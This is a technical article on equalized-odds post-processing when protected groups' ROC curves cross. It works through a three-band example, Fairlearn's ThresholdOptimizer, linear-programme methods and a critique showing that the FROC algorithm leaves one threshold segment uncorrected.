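# Group-fair post-processing when the ROC curves of protected groups cross

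## Group ROC curves, equalized odds and what it means for curves to cross

Group-fair post-processing methods adjust a trained classifier's scores, or the decisions based on them, so that its errors fall equally on different groups of people, such as racial groups or men and women. These methods do not change the model itself, which makes them attractive where retraining is expensive or the model is a trade secret. The model typically gives each case, such as a loan applicant or a chest X-ray, a numerical score. The user picks a threshold and treats every case that scores at or above it as a positive.

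A model can separate positives from negatives better for one group at strict thresholds and better for another at lenient ones. Which group is disadvantaged then depends on where the user sets the threshold. Accounts of these methods often start from the simpler case, in which the model ranks one group well and another badly.

### Error rates and fairness criteria

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of actual positives that the classifier labels positive. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of actual negatives that it labels positive. "Positive" means the outcome the classifier is meant to detect, which may be welcome (repaying a loan) or unwelcome (a disease). Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Classification*, warn that switching between welcome and unwelcome positives often causes confusion, because it reverses which error harms the person.

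At the highest threshold, the classifier labels nobody positive, so the false positive rate (FPR) and true positive rate (TPR) are both 0. Both rise as the threshold falls, until the classifier labels everybody positive and both equal 1. Plotting these (FPR, TPR) pairs with FPR on the horizontal axis gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A perfect classifier would reach the top left corner, and random guessing gives the diagonal. A classifier's operating point is the (FPR, TPR) pair at which it is used.

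Costs and base rates determine how strict that point should be. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, derive the exchange rate: it pays to move right along the curve as long as the curve is steeper than

(cost of a false positive × share of negatives) / (cost of a false negative × share of positives).

With five negatives for every positive and both kinds of error weighted equally, this ratio is 5, and the best point lies far to the left of the curve. If a missed positive is weighted 25 times as heavily as a false alarm, the ratio drops to 1/5 and the best threshold is much more lenient. The same model may therefore reasonably be used at either end of its curve.

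The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the usual single-number summary of the curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counted as half.

To assess fairness, one draws a separate ROC curve for each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds, under which the prediction may depend on group membership only through the true outcome. For a yes-or-no decision, this means that all groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, and so lie at the same point in the ROC plane. Their weaker criterion, equal opportunity, requires only the same TPR. In lending, this means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, with no condition on people who would default.

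### Two curves that cross

A small example makes the difficulty concrete. Suppose that a model sorts the members of two groups, A and B, into a high, a middle and a low score band. Out of every 100 positives and 100 negatives in each group, the bands hold these numbers:

| Score band | A: positives | A: negatives | B: positives | B: negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Middle | 20 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
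| Low | 30 | 60 | 10 | 60 |

A threshold between the high and middle bands catches 50% of A's positives and 30% of B's, at an FPR of 0.1 in both groups. A threshold between the middle and low bands catches 70% of A's positives and 90% of B's, at an FPR of 0.4 in both groups. If the scores spread evenly within each band, straight lines join these points. Group A's curve runs through (0,0), (0.1,0.5), (0.4,0.7) and (1,1), and group B's through (0,0), (0.1,0.3), (0.4,0.9) and (1,1).

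Between FPRs of 0.1 and 0.4, A's TPR is 0.5 + (2/3)(FPR − 0.1) and B's is 0.3 + 2(FPR − 0.1). The curves meet at an FPR of 0.25 and a TPR of 0.60. A's curve is higher to the left of this point, and B's is higher to the right. A crossing is a point, other than the curves' endpoints, where two group curves meet and swap order.

Adding up the areas under the three segments gives:

- A: 0.025 + 0.18 + 0.51 = 0.715
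- B: 0.015 + 0.18 + 0.57 = 0.765

B's whole advantage in these totals comes from FPRs above 0.4. Up to that point the area under A's curve is slightly larger, 0.205 against 0.195, so a user who would never tolerate 40% false positives has no reason to count B as the favoured group. An auditor who compared only the totals would conclude that the model works better for B, which is wrong at strict thresholds.

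This is a general weakness of comparing AUCs, because differences of opposite sign cancel in the total when curves cross, as Borchers and Baker (2024) explain in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives an example of two curves with the same area, where one reaches a TPR of 80% while its FPR is still under 10%, and the other reaches only 50%. Provost and Fawcett concluded that one classifier is better than another without qualification only if it dominates over the whole space. Likewise, if neither group's curve dominates, we can say "better for B" only with reference to a specific operating point.

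Both curves pass through every TPR between 0 and 1, so equal opportunity can be satisfied at any of them, but the group with the higher FPR changes where the curves cross. In the example, A has an FPR of 0.1 and B has 0.2 at a common TPR of 0.5, while at a common TPR of 0.7, A has 0.4 and B has 0.3.

### Reaching points below a curve

Using one threshold per group keeps each group on its own curve. Post-processing can reach other points by choosing between thresholds at random. For example, it can flip a fair coin for each member of group A, applying the threshold between the high and middle bands on heads and the threshold between the middle and low bands on tails. A negative then gets a positive label with probability ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.25, and a positive does with probability ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.60. The resulting point is halfway between the two thresholds' points. Provost and Fawcett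 showed that a weighted coin can reach every other point on the line between two classifiers' points. Applying the right-hand classifier with probability *w* gives the point a fraction *w* of the way from the left end to the right.

In this case the mixture lands on A's curve because the curve is straight there. Mixing thresholds that are further apart gives points below the curve. For example, applying the threshold at (0.4, 0.7) to a random half of A and labeling the rest negative gives (0.2, 0.35), whereas a single threshold with an FPR of 0.2 would give A a TPR of about 0.57. The worse point can be useful because equalized odds requires the groups to have the same FPR and TPR.

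A group's ROC convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains its ROC curve, and it consists of all the points the group can reach by mixing thresholds. Hardt and colleagues search for equalized-odds solutions where the hulls of all groups overlap, and Jiang and Dobriban (2025) build a newer method on the same regions in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*. Mixing thresholds cannot lift a group above its hull, so if two curves meet only at the corners, the remedy described in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) is to worsen performance for the group with the higher curve until it meets the other curve.

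Randomization also has drawbacks for individuals. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) works through a credit-scoring case in which applicants below a lower threshold never get a loan, those above an upper threshold always do, and those in between get one with a fixed probability. White applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both had a 50% chance, although the applicant with 25 was 6.6 times as likely to default. Black applicants between their own two thresholds had a 97.2% chance, which the rule offered to no white applicant. A point where two groups' ROC curves cross is attractive because each group can reach it with one fixed threshold, so no loan is decided at random.

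### The same point at different thresholds

A group's ROC curve shows which pairs of false positive and true positive rates the group can have, but not which threshold produces each pair. Where two groups' curves cross, the groups may therefore need different thresholds to reach the same rates, so a crossing is easy to misread as a point where the model already treats both groups alike.

Hardt and colleagues distinguish identical ROC curves from matching ones. If *C*ₐ(*t*) is the point that group *a* occupies at threshold *t*, the curves are identical when *C*ₐ(*t*) is the same for all groups at every *t*. They are matching when they cover the same set of points, even if the groups reach those points at different thresholds. With identical curves, the score satisfies equalized odds at any common threshold without correction. Matching curves guarantee only that a correction without randomness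 exists. In their illustration, one group's scores are the other's plus a constant, so the plotted curves coincide even though every common threshold puts the groups at different points.

Crossing curves are neither identical nor matching, since they share only isolated points between the corners, but the distinction between identical and matching still applies at each shared point. Suppose the running example uses a scale from 0 to 100, and group A's low, middle and high bands are 10–40, 40–70 and 70–100. If B's bands have the same limits, a threshold of 55 cuts both middle bands in half and puts both groups at (0.25, 0.60), so the groups happen to reach this point at the same threshold.

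If every score in group B now drops by 10, the order of people within B stays the same, so B's ROC curve and AUC do not change and the two curves still cross at (0.25, 0.60). But at a common threshold of 55, only the top sixth of B's middle band passes, which puts B at (0.15, 0.40) while A stays at (0.25, 0.60). B needs a threshold of 45 to reach the crossing. Equal error rates at a crossing therefore require group-specific thresholds, unless the two thresholds happen to coincide, and a user who is not allowed to consider group membership when deciding cannot apply separate thresholds.

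Shifts of this kind seem to be common in medical imaging. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, trained neural networks on two public collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and set each threshold to give an FPR of 0.20 over all patients. The racial groups' ROC curves had similar shapes, but for the label "no finding" in MIMIC-CXR, the FPR of Black patients was five percentage points above the target and that of Asian patients three points below it. TPR usually moved in the same direction, and the difference between the two rates stayed largely constant, so the researchers concluded that the models mostly performed differently across groups, not worse. For fluid around the lungs in CheXpert, however, Black patients also had a lower AUC, which no choice of thresholds can raise,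 and the gap remained after the researchers resampled the test set to balance age and disease prevalence.

To see whether the pattern holds more widely, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models separately within each of the two hospitals behind those collections, with one threshold per model for all patients. No model had a statistically significant race difference in AUC in either hospital. The race difference in FPR was significant in 107 models in MIMIC-CXR and 54 in CheXpert. Across all the models, the median difference was 12 extra false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding in MIMIC-CXR and 6 in CheXpert. The group with the lowest FPR also tended to have the lowest TPR, which a shift along similar curves would produce.

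This is good evidence that a shared threshold often gives each group a different operating point, but weaker evidence that the groups' curves match. In the median model, an AUC difference had to exceed about 0.08 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.065 in CheXpert to count as significant, even before correction for multiple testing, so a gap like the 0.05 between A and B would usually have been missed. Curves with equal AUCs can also cross, because the areas between them on either side of the crossing can cancel. Determining whether two groups' curves match or cross therefore requires comparing them point by point.

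The effect of a crossing on post-processing has to be considered separately for a correction at one operating point and for a correction meant to hold at every threshold. A lender that keeps one cut-off for years needs equal error rates at a single operating point. The crossing is such a point and requires no randomization, though Hardt and colleagues caution that it may be a poor trade-off between the two kinds of error. A user who moves the threshold as costs or demand change needs a correction that holds along the whole curve. Vummintala, Das and Gujar (2024) designed such a method in *FROC*, but it designates one group's curve as the upper one throughout, and they left intersecting curves to future work.

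## Theory for one operating point: equalized odds when the curves cross

A lender with a single cut-off needs a point in the ROC plane that both groups can reach, and wants the one with the lowest expected loss. Hardt and colleagues find it with a geometric construction that works the same whether or not the group curves cross. But a crossing affects which group has to give up accuracy and whether anyone's label depends on chance.

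### The construction

The construction starts with each group's ROC convex hull. Hardt and colleagues leave out points below the diagonal, which are worse than random guessing. In the running example, both curves become less steep from left to right, so each curve is the upper edge of its hull.

The groups' common point must lie where all the hulls overlap. The upper edge of this overlap is the pointwise minimum of the group curves, the lowest TPR at each FPR. (If a curve is not concave, the upper edge of its hull replaces it.) In the example, the minimum follows B's curve from (0,0) through (0.1, 0.3) to the crossing at (0.25, 0.60), and then A's curve through (0.4, 0.7) to (1,1). The area under it is 0.69, less than A's 0.715 and B's 0.765, because it follows the lower curve at each FPR.

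The next step is to choose a point on this edge. In the version that Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, use, the expected cost of a point is

The expected cost at an operating point is FPR × (cost of a false positive × share of negatives) + (1 − TPR) × (cost of a false negative × share of positives).

Only the ratio of the first bracket to the second affects the choice. This cost ratio is the exchange rate that Provost and Fawcett derived. Points of equal cost lie on straight lines whose slope is the cost ratio, and the best point is on the highest such line that touches the overlap. Along the upper edge, the cost first falls and then rises, so ternary search can find the minimum by repeatedly comparing two points and discarding the part of the range beyond the worse one.

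Finally, each group needs a rule that puts it at the chosen point. If a group's curve passes through the point, the group uses one fixed threshold. If the curve passes above the point, the group mixes two thresholds, randomizing only the cases that score between them. Two thresholds are enough because every point in the hull lies on a line segment between two points of the curve.

Suppose the chosen point is (0.1, 0.3). Group B reaches it with a threshold between its high and middle bands. Group A could have a TPR of 0.5 at that FPR, so its TPR has to be lowered to 0.3. One way is to label members of A negative if they score below about 61 on the 0-to-100 scale, and label the rest positive with probability 7/13, or about 54%. A threshold of 61 alone would put A at about (0.186, 0.557), and multiplying both rates by 7/13 gives (0.1, 0.3).

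### Which group gives way

If one group's curve lies above the other's everywhere, the pointwise minimum is the lower curve, and the group with the higher curve has to drop below its own curve whatever the misclassification costs are.

When the curves cross, the cost ratio determines which group must operate below its own ROC curve. The table shows the best points in the example, where each group has as many positives as negatives. The cost ratio is therefore the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative.

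| Cost ratio | Best point for A alone | Best point for B alone | Best common point | Group that has to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | (0.1, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | A |
| 2 to 3 | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.3) | A |
| 2/3 to 2 | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.9) | (0.25, 0.60) | Both |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | (0.4, 0.7) | (0.4, 0.9) | (0.4, 0.7) | B |
| 1/6 to 1/2 | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0.9) | (1, 1) | B |

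In the top and bottom rows, equalized odds makes the score useless: the best common rule labels nobody positive, or everybody.

The crossing is the best common point for every cost ratio between 2/3 and 2, which are the slopes of A's and B's curves at that point. The same holds for any two curves that only flatten from left to right. The curve that is lower before the crossing must be steeper there to overtake the other, so the pointwise minimum has a corner, and a corner is the best point for a range of cost ratios. The range narrows as the two slopes get closer. When they are almost equal, the crossing is no more likely to be the best choice than the points around it.

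Both groups can operate at the crossing without randomization, but each does worse there than at its own optimum. With a cost ratio of 1, minimizing cost is the same as maximizing TPR minus FPR. Optimized separately, A would reach 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.40 and B would reach 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.50, which averages 0.45 if the groups are the same size. At the crossing, both are at 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35, so A loses 0.05 and B loses 0.15.

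At other cost ratios, the crossing can be the poor trade-off that Hardt and colleagues warn about. If a false positive costs 2.5 times as much as a false negative, the quantity to maximize is TPR − 2.5 × FPR. The crossing scores 0.60 − 0.625 = −0.025, while the point (0.1, 0.3) scores 0.05. Labeling nobody positive scores 0, so a lender who chose the crossing just to avoid randomization would do better without the model.

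Small and colleagues give simpler advice for two groups, which is to use a single threshold where the curves meet and, if they meet more than once, to choose the meeting point closest to (0,1). This is sound only if the cost ratio falls in the right range. In the example, the crossing is 0.47 from (0,1) and the point (0.4, 0.7) is 0.50 away, but at a cost ratio of 0.6 the more distant point has the lower cost.

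They also point out that three or more groups are very unlikely to share one crossing. However, if a third group's curve passes above (0.25, 0.60), that point still lies in every hull and is still the best one for the same cost ratios. Only the third group then needs a randomized threshold. If the third curve passes below that point, the best common point moves.

A user also needs the scores to take advantage of a crossing. If a vendor supplies only yes-or-no decisions, each group's reachable region above the diagonal shrinks to a triangle with corners at (0,0), the group's current operating point and (1,1). If the vendor's threshold lies between the high and middle bands, A is at (0.1, 0.5), B is at (0.1, 0.3), and B's triangle lies inside A's. With a cost ratio of 1, the best common point is then B's operating point, where TPR minus FPR is 0.20. If the threshold lies between the middle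 and low bands, A's triangle lies inside B's and the best common value is 0.30. In both cases one group appears to do better throughout, and the user cannot reach the 0.35 available at the crossing.

Even when the scores are available, the pointwise minimum limits only what this model can achieve. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, prove that training a classifier under the equalized-odds constraint, with all features available, does at least as well as correcting an unconstrained classifier's decisions afterwards. Hardt and colleagues show, however, that post-processing loses nothing if the score equals the true probability of a positive given the person's features and group. For other scores, the loss grows at most in proportion to the score's distance from that ideal, measured as the largest difference, for any group, outcome and threshold, in the share of people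 who pass. The case for post-processing therefore depends on how good the original score is.

### Allowing a small gap

Many users would accept error rates that are nearly equal. Cruz and Hardt show how to minimize the total loss when the groups' TPRs may differ by at most *r*, and their FPRs likewise. Each group now has its own point, which must lie inside its own hull and is therefore a weighted average of the hull's corners, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The group's TPR and FPR are linear in these weights, and so are the limits on the gaps. The total loss is linear too, with each group counting in proportion to its share of all negatives and all positives. The problem is therefore a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently.

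This programme requires each group's point to lie in that group's hull and the points to be close together. These conditions don't depend on which group has the higher curve, so a crossing needs no special case.

In the example, with a cost ratio of 1, equal-sized groups and a slack of *r* = 0.1, one optimum puts A at (0.175, 0.55) and B at (0.275, 0.65). TPR minus FPR is 0.375 in both groups, up from 0.35 at the crossing. Each 0.1 of slack raises the average of this difference across the two groups by 0.025 until, at a slack of 0.4, both groups are at their own best points and the average is back to 0.45.

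Other solutions have the same total loss. Putting A at (0.4, 0.7) and B at (0.35, 0.80) also gives an average of 0.375, but now A has 0.30 and B has 0.45. A solver that minimizes only total loss may return either solution, so a user who cares how the groups share the benefit has to add a condition that specifies it.

Under exact equality, all groups are at the same point, so their relative sizes have no effect once the cost ratio is fixed. With slack, group size also matters, and the programme favors the larger group. If A had four times as many members as B, the optimum for *r* = 0.1 would put A at its own best point, (0.1, 0.5), and B at (0.2, 0.5), far from B's best point, (0.4, 0.9).

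Slack can also remove the need for randomization. In an illustration by Cruz and Hardt, exact equality forced some groups below their curves, but a slack of 0.05 let every group return to the edge of its hull. If no single threshold produces the best point even with slack, their software, error_parity, mixes at most two thresholds and, if necessary, purely random labels, according to the *Core concepts* page of its documentation.

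### Demographic parity and predictive parity

*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* adds further fairness criteria in the same plane. Demographic parity requires all groups to receive positive labels at the same rate. If a share π of a group's members are actual positives, this rate is

π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR.

The expression is linear in the group's TPR and FPR, so the condition fits straight into a linear programme. Predictive parity requires a positive label to be correct equally often in every group. The share of correct positive labels is

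π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

which is a ratio, and so not linear. But if the share has to equal a given value *q*, multiplying both sides by the denominator gives a linear condition, which places the group's point on a straight line through (0,0). With a tolerance, the line widens into a wedge. The method therefore tries a grid of values for *q*, solves a linear programme for each, and keeps the cheapest solution. It then reaches the resulting points with mixtures of thresholds that change as few of the original decisions as possible. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* also uses a linear programme for demographic parity and equalized odds, but its definition of fairness cannot express predictive parity.

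The additional conditions again apply to each group's point regardless of which curve is higher, so they work equally well when the curves cross. Whether they have a solution depends largely on how common positives are in each group. In the example, half of each group are positives, and the crossing satisfies all three criteria. At the crossing, 42.5% of each group receives a positive label, and about 71% of those labels are correct.

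Now suppose that only 20% of B's members are positives. At the crossing, the groups' TPRs and FPRs are still equal, but 32% of B's members receive positive labels, and only 37.5% of those labels are correct. This illustrates a known result, which Tang and Zhang recount, that an imperfect classifier cannot satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity when groups differ in their share of positives.

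Exact predictive parity is impossible here even without equalized odds. At most 43% of B's positive labels are correct at any point in B's hull, while for A the share is always at least 50%. The linear programme therefore has no solution for any *q* until the tolerance reaches about seven percentage points.

### How Fairlearn handles a crossing

Fairlearn, an open-source Python toolkit, implements the construction for equalized odds in its ThresholdOptimizer tool. According to its user guide, two groups' rates are equal wherever their curves intersect. The tool does not search for intersections, however. It uses the overlap of the regions under the curves, so only the lower curve's points are available. According to the reference documentation, it evaluates these points on a grid of FPR values (1,000 by default) and picks the value with the best accuracy or balanced accuracy. If the curves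 cross, the lower curve belongs to a different group on each side of the crossing, but the calculation does not change.

Balanced accuracy is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR. Maximizing it is the same as using a cost ratio of 1, so in the running example the tool would choose the crossing. If a crossing falls between two grid values, the chosen FPR differs from the FPR at the crossing by less than about 0.001.

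When a group's curve passes above the chosen point, the tool randomizes differently from the two-threshold rule. It ignores the scores of a random share of the group, called *p_ignore* in the documentation, and gives those people a positive label with a fixed probability. It would bring A from (0.1, 0.5) down to (0.1, 0.3) by ignoring the scores of half the group and labeling 10% of that half positive. The FPR stays at 0.1, and the TPR becomes ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.3. The two-threshold rule reaches the same point without giving a positive label to anyone in A who scores below 61, but with the tool's method even the lowest scorer has a 5% chance of one. The user guide warns that giving everyone some chance of a positive label, regardless of their features, is unacceptable in some applications.

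In the guide's example, a model predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital, with equalized odds across six racial categories. The tool ignored the score for 44.5% of Asian patients, whose curve lay above all the others, and for none of the patients in the category "Other". The guide calls this "leveling down", because the better-off group loses without any gain in absolute terms for the worse-off group. Where two curves cross, *p_ignore* is zero for both groups, so neither has this kind of loss.

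Even then, the tool may randomize. Patients in the category "Other" faced a cut-off of 0.113 with a probability of 37% and one of 0.069 with a probability of 63%, although their *p_ignore* was zero. The chosen point lay between two corners of their hull, and the tool reaches such a point by randomizing between the thresholds at the corners. In the running example, it could choose between cut-offs of 70 and 40 for A with equal probability, although a single cut-off of 55 gives the same rates. A user who wants to benefit from a crossing should therefore check whether a single threshold gives the same rates. Fairlearn has a setting for approximate equality, but not for equalized odds, so a user who wants approximate equalized odds needs something like Cruz and Hardt's package.

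### Randomized and fixed rules

Small and colleagues object to giving people with very different scores the same chance, as in the credit-scoring case described earlier. They also object that two people on either side of a threshold have very different chances despite nearly identical scores. Their remedy keeps the two thresholds but makes the probability rise continuously from 0 at the lower one to 1 at the upper one. They offer several shapes for the rise, from straight lines to a fourth-order polynomial, and look for thresholds that satisfy equalized odds with the chosen shape. In the credit data, this barely affected accuracy or the gaps in error rates. The white applicant with a score of 49.5 was now between 2.6 and 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one with a score of 25, rather than equally likely.

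This answers the complaint that unequal people get equal odds. It does not prevent leveling down, because the group as a whole still has to end up below its own curve. It also does not count in favor of crossings. Small and colleagues judge a rule by how steeply a person's chances change with the score. At a single fixed threshold the chances jump from 0 to 1, so by that standard the fixed rule is worse than the coin flip it replaces.

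Randomization can also make a fair classifier more accurate. Agarwal and Deshpande (2022) give an example with demographic parity in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*. All members of one group have the same features, and three quarters of them are positives. The other group is the same size and has two equal halves, one with as many positives as negatives and one with only negatives. A deterministic rule must accept all or none of the first group, so it can equalize acceptance rates only by accepting everybody or nobody, and either way it is wrong half the time. Accepting a random half of the first group and the half of the second that contains positives also equalizes the rates, but is wrong only 3/8 of the time.

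Under a randomized rule, the same person may get a different decision on a second try, a practical drawback that Agarwal and Deshpande acknowledge. Tang and Zhang add that misusing such a rule may turn it back into a deterministic one that is generally unfair.

Tang and Zhang also show that a fixed rule satisfies equalized odds only if it gives each label to some members of every group, and if it labels the same share of positives as positive in every group and the same share of negatives as positive in every group. They regard this as a demanding condition that a rule designed for accuracy will generally fail. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a randomized rule can always satisfy equalized odds and still do better than guessing.

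With one threshold per group, equalized odds holds only where the curves meet. Other fixed rules can reach points below a curve, but they are hard to defend. For example, group A would reach (0.1, 0.3) without randomization if the lender accepted scores above about 83.8 and scores between about 65.4 and 70, and refused everyone else. An applicant with a score of 68 would then get a loan, while one with a score of 80 would not. A lender who rules out both randomization and such reversals can have exact equalized odds only at a crossing, however much that costs. Otherwise, the lender has to accept a gap between the groups.

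## Analysis of a one-sided algorithm: FROC and the segment it cannot correct

A correction for one operating point holds only while the user keeps that point. Lenders may raise their cut-offs when defaults rise, and hospitals may lower theirs when they have room for more follow-up tests. Chen and Wu (2020), in *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification*, explain why rates that are equal at one threshold often become unequal when it changes. The share of a group that passes a threshold is the part of its score distribution above it, so two distributions with different shapes can have equal shares above one threshold and unequal shares above another. In the running example, a common threshold of 55 gives both groups an FPR of 0.25 and a TPR of 0.60. If the lender raises it to 70, both FPRs fall to 0.1, but A's TPR falls to 0.5 and B's to 0.3.

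Most post-processing methods turn scores directly into labels, according to *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, so the user has to repeat the correction whenever the threshold changes. Methods that pick one operating point per group, such as the one in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, have the same limitation. The alternative is to correct the score itself so that the groups have nearly equal rates at any threshold.

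Chen and Wu require equalized odds at every common threshold. This holds if the positives in both groups have the same score distribution, and the negatives do too. Their method penalizes differences between these distributions during training, so it cannot be used without retraining the model. They also mention a post-processing shortcut, which remaps one group's scores until their histogram matches the other group's. But a remapping that preserves the order of the scores does not change the group's ROC curve, so it cannot bring two crossing curves together. Bringing them together requires randomization, which FROC uses.

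### How FROC works

Vummintala and colleagues call their condition ε₁-Equalized ROC. As the algorithm applies it, the condition limits the distance between the two groups' points at each threshold:

|FPR of A − FPR of B| + |TPR of A − TPR of B| ≤ ε.

This sum is the L1 distance, which is the distance between two points when moving only horizontally and vertically. With ε = 0, the condition is equalized odds at every threshold. FROC searches for the score that loses the least AUC among those that satisfy the condition and can be produced by randomizing the original score. Points within ε of each other in L1 distance are also within ε in straight-line distance, but the proof that the loss is minimal covers only L1.

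The algorithm samples both groups' curves at *k* evenly spaced thresholds and joins each group's points with straight lines. The lines cut off area wherever the true curve bulges between two samples. If the TPR changes at a rate of at most *u*ₜ as the threshold moves, and the FPR at a rate of at most *u*ᶠ, the area lost between two neighbouring samples is at most that of a right triangle with legs *u*ₜ/*k* and *u*ᶠ/*k*. With *k* such triangles, the total loss is at most *u*ₜ*u*ᶠ/(2*k*), so sampling more thresholds can make it arbitrarily small.

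The curve that is higher over most of its length gets the label "up", and the other gets the label "down". FROC never changes the down curve, which it treats as "implicitly fair". Around each sampled point of the down curve, the points within L1 distance ε form a rhombus, with corners ε above, below, left and right of the centre. The algorithm then takes the up curve's point for the same threshold and applies the first of these rules that fits:

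1. If the up curve meets the edge of the rhombus, CutShift moves the up point to one of the places where they meet.
2. If the up point lies below the down curve, it stays where it is.
3. In all other cases, UpShift moves the up point to the top corner of the rhombus, or LeftShift moves it to the left corner, whichever costs less area.

UpShift gives the up group the down group's FPR and a TPR ε above the down group's. LeftShift gives it the down group's TPR and an FPR ε below the down group's. To choose between them, the algorithm compares the areas of two quadrilaterals, each formed by the up point, its two neighbours on the up curve and one of the corners. The quadrilaterals differ only in that corner, so LeftShift loses less area under the curve if the line through the two neighbours has a slope above 1, and UpShift loses less if the slope is below 1.

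The last step is to build a classifier that produces the new points. Like Fairlearn, FROC does this by ignoring the scores of a random share of the group. To move B from (0.4, 0.9) to (0.4, 0.75), it can apply the original threshold to a random 70% of B, label 18% negative and label the remaining 12% positive.

### The optimality theorem and its assumptions

Vummintala and colleagues prove that FROC loses the least possible AUC for a given ε if the curves are piecewise linear and two assumptions hold:

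- The FPR of each up point lies between the FPRs of the down curve's points one threshold earlier and one threshold later.
- The up curve meets the edge of any rhombus at most twice.

The FROC paper shows that a point inside a rhombus can always recover some area by moving to the edge, so the best points lie on the edges. If the up curve cuts the edge, the best point is the intersection whose FPR is closer to that of the original point. Otherwise, the best point is the top or left corner.

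Under these assumptions, processing each threshold takes a fixed amount of work, so the running time is proportional to *k*. Without them, each CutShift may have to search the whole up curve, so the running time grows with *k*².

The FROC paper states that the method's output remains fair even if the assumptions fail, although it may then lose more AUC than necessary. The appendix makes the same claim for curves that intersect more than twice. In its summary of Vummintala's thesis on the method, the authors' institute, IIIT Hyderabad (2025), also describes a guarantee for any threshold, with no exception for crossing curves.

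The main text of the FROC paper is more cautious. It defends the up and down labels on the grounds that most of the curves the authors examined either did not cross or crossed only where they expected no practitioner to operate, and it leaves intersecting curves to future work. The guarantee therefore depends on the up curve being the higher one, a condition missing from the theorem's assumptions. The extension to more than two groups also depends on this condition, because it starts with the second-lowest curve and works upwards, and crossing curves have no single order from bottom to top.

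### What happens when the curves cross

In the running example, B's curve is higher at every FPR above 0.25, so B is "up" and A is "down". Let ε be 0.05, and let the algorithm sample 100 thresholds on the 0-to-100 scale, with the same band limits for both groups. The corners of both curves fall on sampled thresholds, so straight lines between the sampled points reproduce the curves exactly. Both of the theorem's assumptions hold, because the groups have the same FPR at every threshold and B's curve meets each rhombus at most twice.

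The table shows what the algorithm does at six of these thresholds. The last column gives the L1 distance between the groups afterwards, which should be at most 0.05.

| Threshold | A's point | B's point before | Move | B's point after | Distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | (0.05, 0.25) | (0.05, 0.15) | CutShift | (0.088, 0.263) | 0.05 |
| 70 | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.3) | None | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.20 |
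| 60 | (0.2, 0.567) | (0.2, 0.5) | CutShift | (0.239, 0.578) | 0.05 |
| 50 | (0.3, 0.633) | (0.3, 0.7) | CutShift | (0.283, 0.667) | 0.05 |
| 45 | (0.35, 0.667) | (0.35, 0.8) | LeftShift | (0.3, 0.667) | 0.05 |
| 40 | (0.4, 0.7) | (0.4, 0.9) | UpShift | (0.4, 0.75) | 0.05 |

The algorithm fails at a threshold of 70. The point on B's curve closest to A's (0.1, 0.5) is (0.2, 0.5), at a distance of 0.1, so the curve lies outside the rhombus and CutShift does not apply. B's own point lies below A's curve, so the second rule leaves it at (0.1, 0.3). B's TPR stays 0.2 below A's, four times the permitted distance.

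A better rule for moving B would not solve this, because randomization can take B only to points on or below its own curve, and all of these are at least 0.1 away from A's point. Meeting the condition requires lowering A, which the algorithm never does because A's curve is labeled "down".

The same thing happens at every sampled threshold from 63 to 79, where the FPR runs from 0.07 to 0.17 and B's TPR is 0.11 to 0.20 too low. FROC cannot correct this segment, so the claim that its output is always fair is wrong for crossing curves unless the down curve stays within ε of the up curve wherever the down curve is higher. This also applies to curves that intersect more than twice, since they too have stretches where the down curve is higher.

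Swapping the labels moves the uncorrected segment to the other side of the crossing. If A is "up" and B is "down", the algorithm leaves A's point unchanged at FPRs from about 0.29 to 0.85. At an FPR of 0.4, for example, A's TPR stays at 0.7 while B's is 0.9. The original labels leave a shorter segment uncorrected, but it lies at strict thresholds, and a lender who operates there gets no benefit from the correction at more lenient ones.

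CutShift has a second fault at the edge of the uncorrected segment. At a threshold of 81, it moves B to (0.11, 0.32), but at 79 it leaves B at (0.07, 0.21). A lender who lowered the threshold from 81 to 79 to make more loans would therefore make fewer to members of B, both those who would repay and those who would default.

CutShift also moves points that need no correction. At a threshold of 55, both groups are already at the crossing, (0.25, 0.60). B's curve passes through the middle of the rhombus, so the algorithm moves B's point to the edge, at (0.267, 0.633), which is 0.05 away from A's. At 60, it selects the more distant of two intersections, although by the theorem it should select the closer one, (0.217, 0.533). The pseudocode's test for choosing between the intersections works if the up curve passes above the centre of the rhombus, but here it passes below. These two faults are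 less serious, because B's point remains within ε of A's.

### Same false positive rate or same threshold

The formal definition of Equalized ROC differs from the condition that the algorithm applies. If ROC(α) is a group's TPR at an FPR of α, the definition requires

|ROC of A at α − ROC of B at α| ≤ ε for every α between 0 and 1.

This compares the heights of the two curves at the same FPR. The algorithm instead compares the two groups' points at the same threshold, which fits the paper's remark that its condition extends equalized odds to all thresholds. Either condition can hold without the other.

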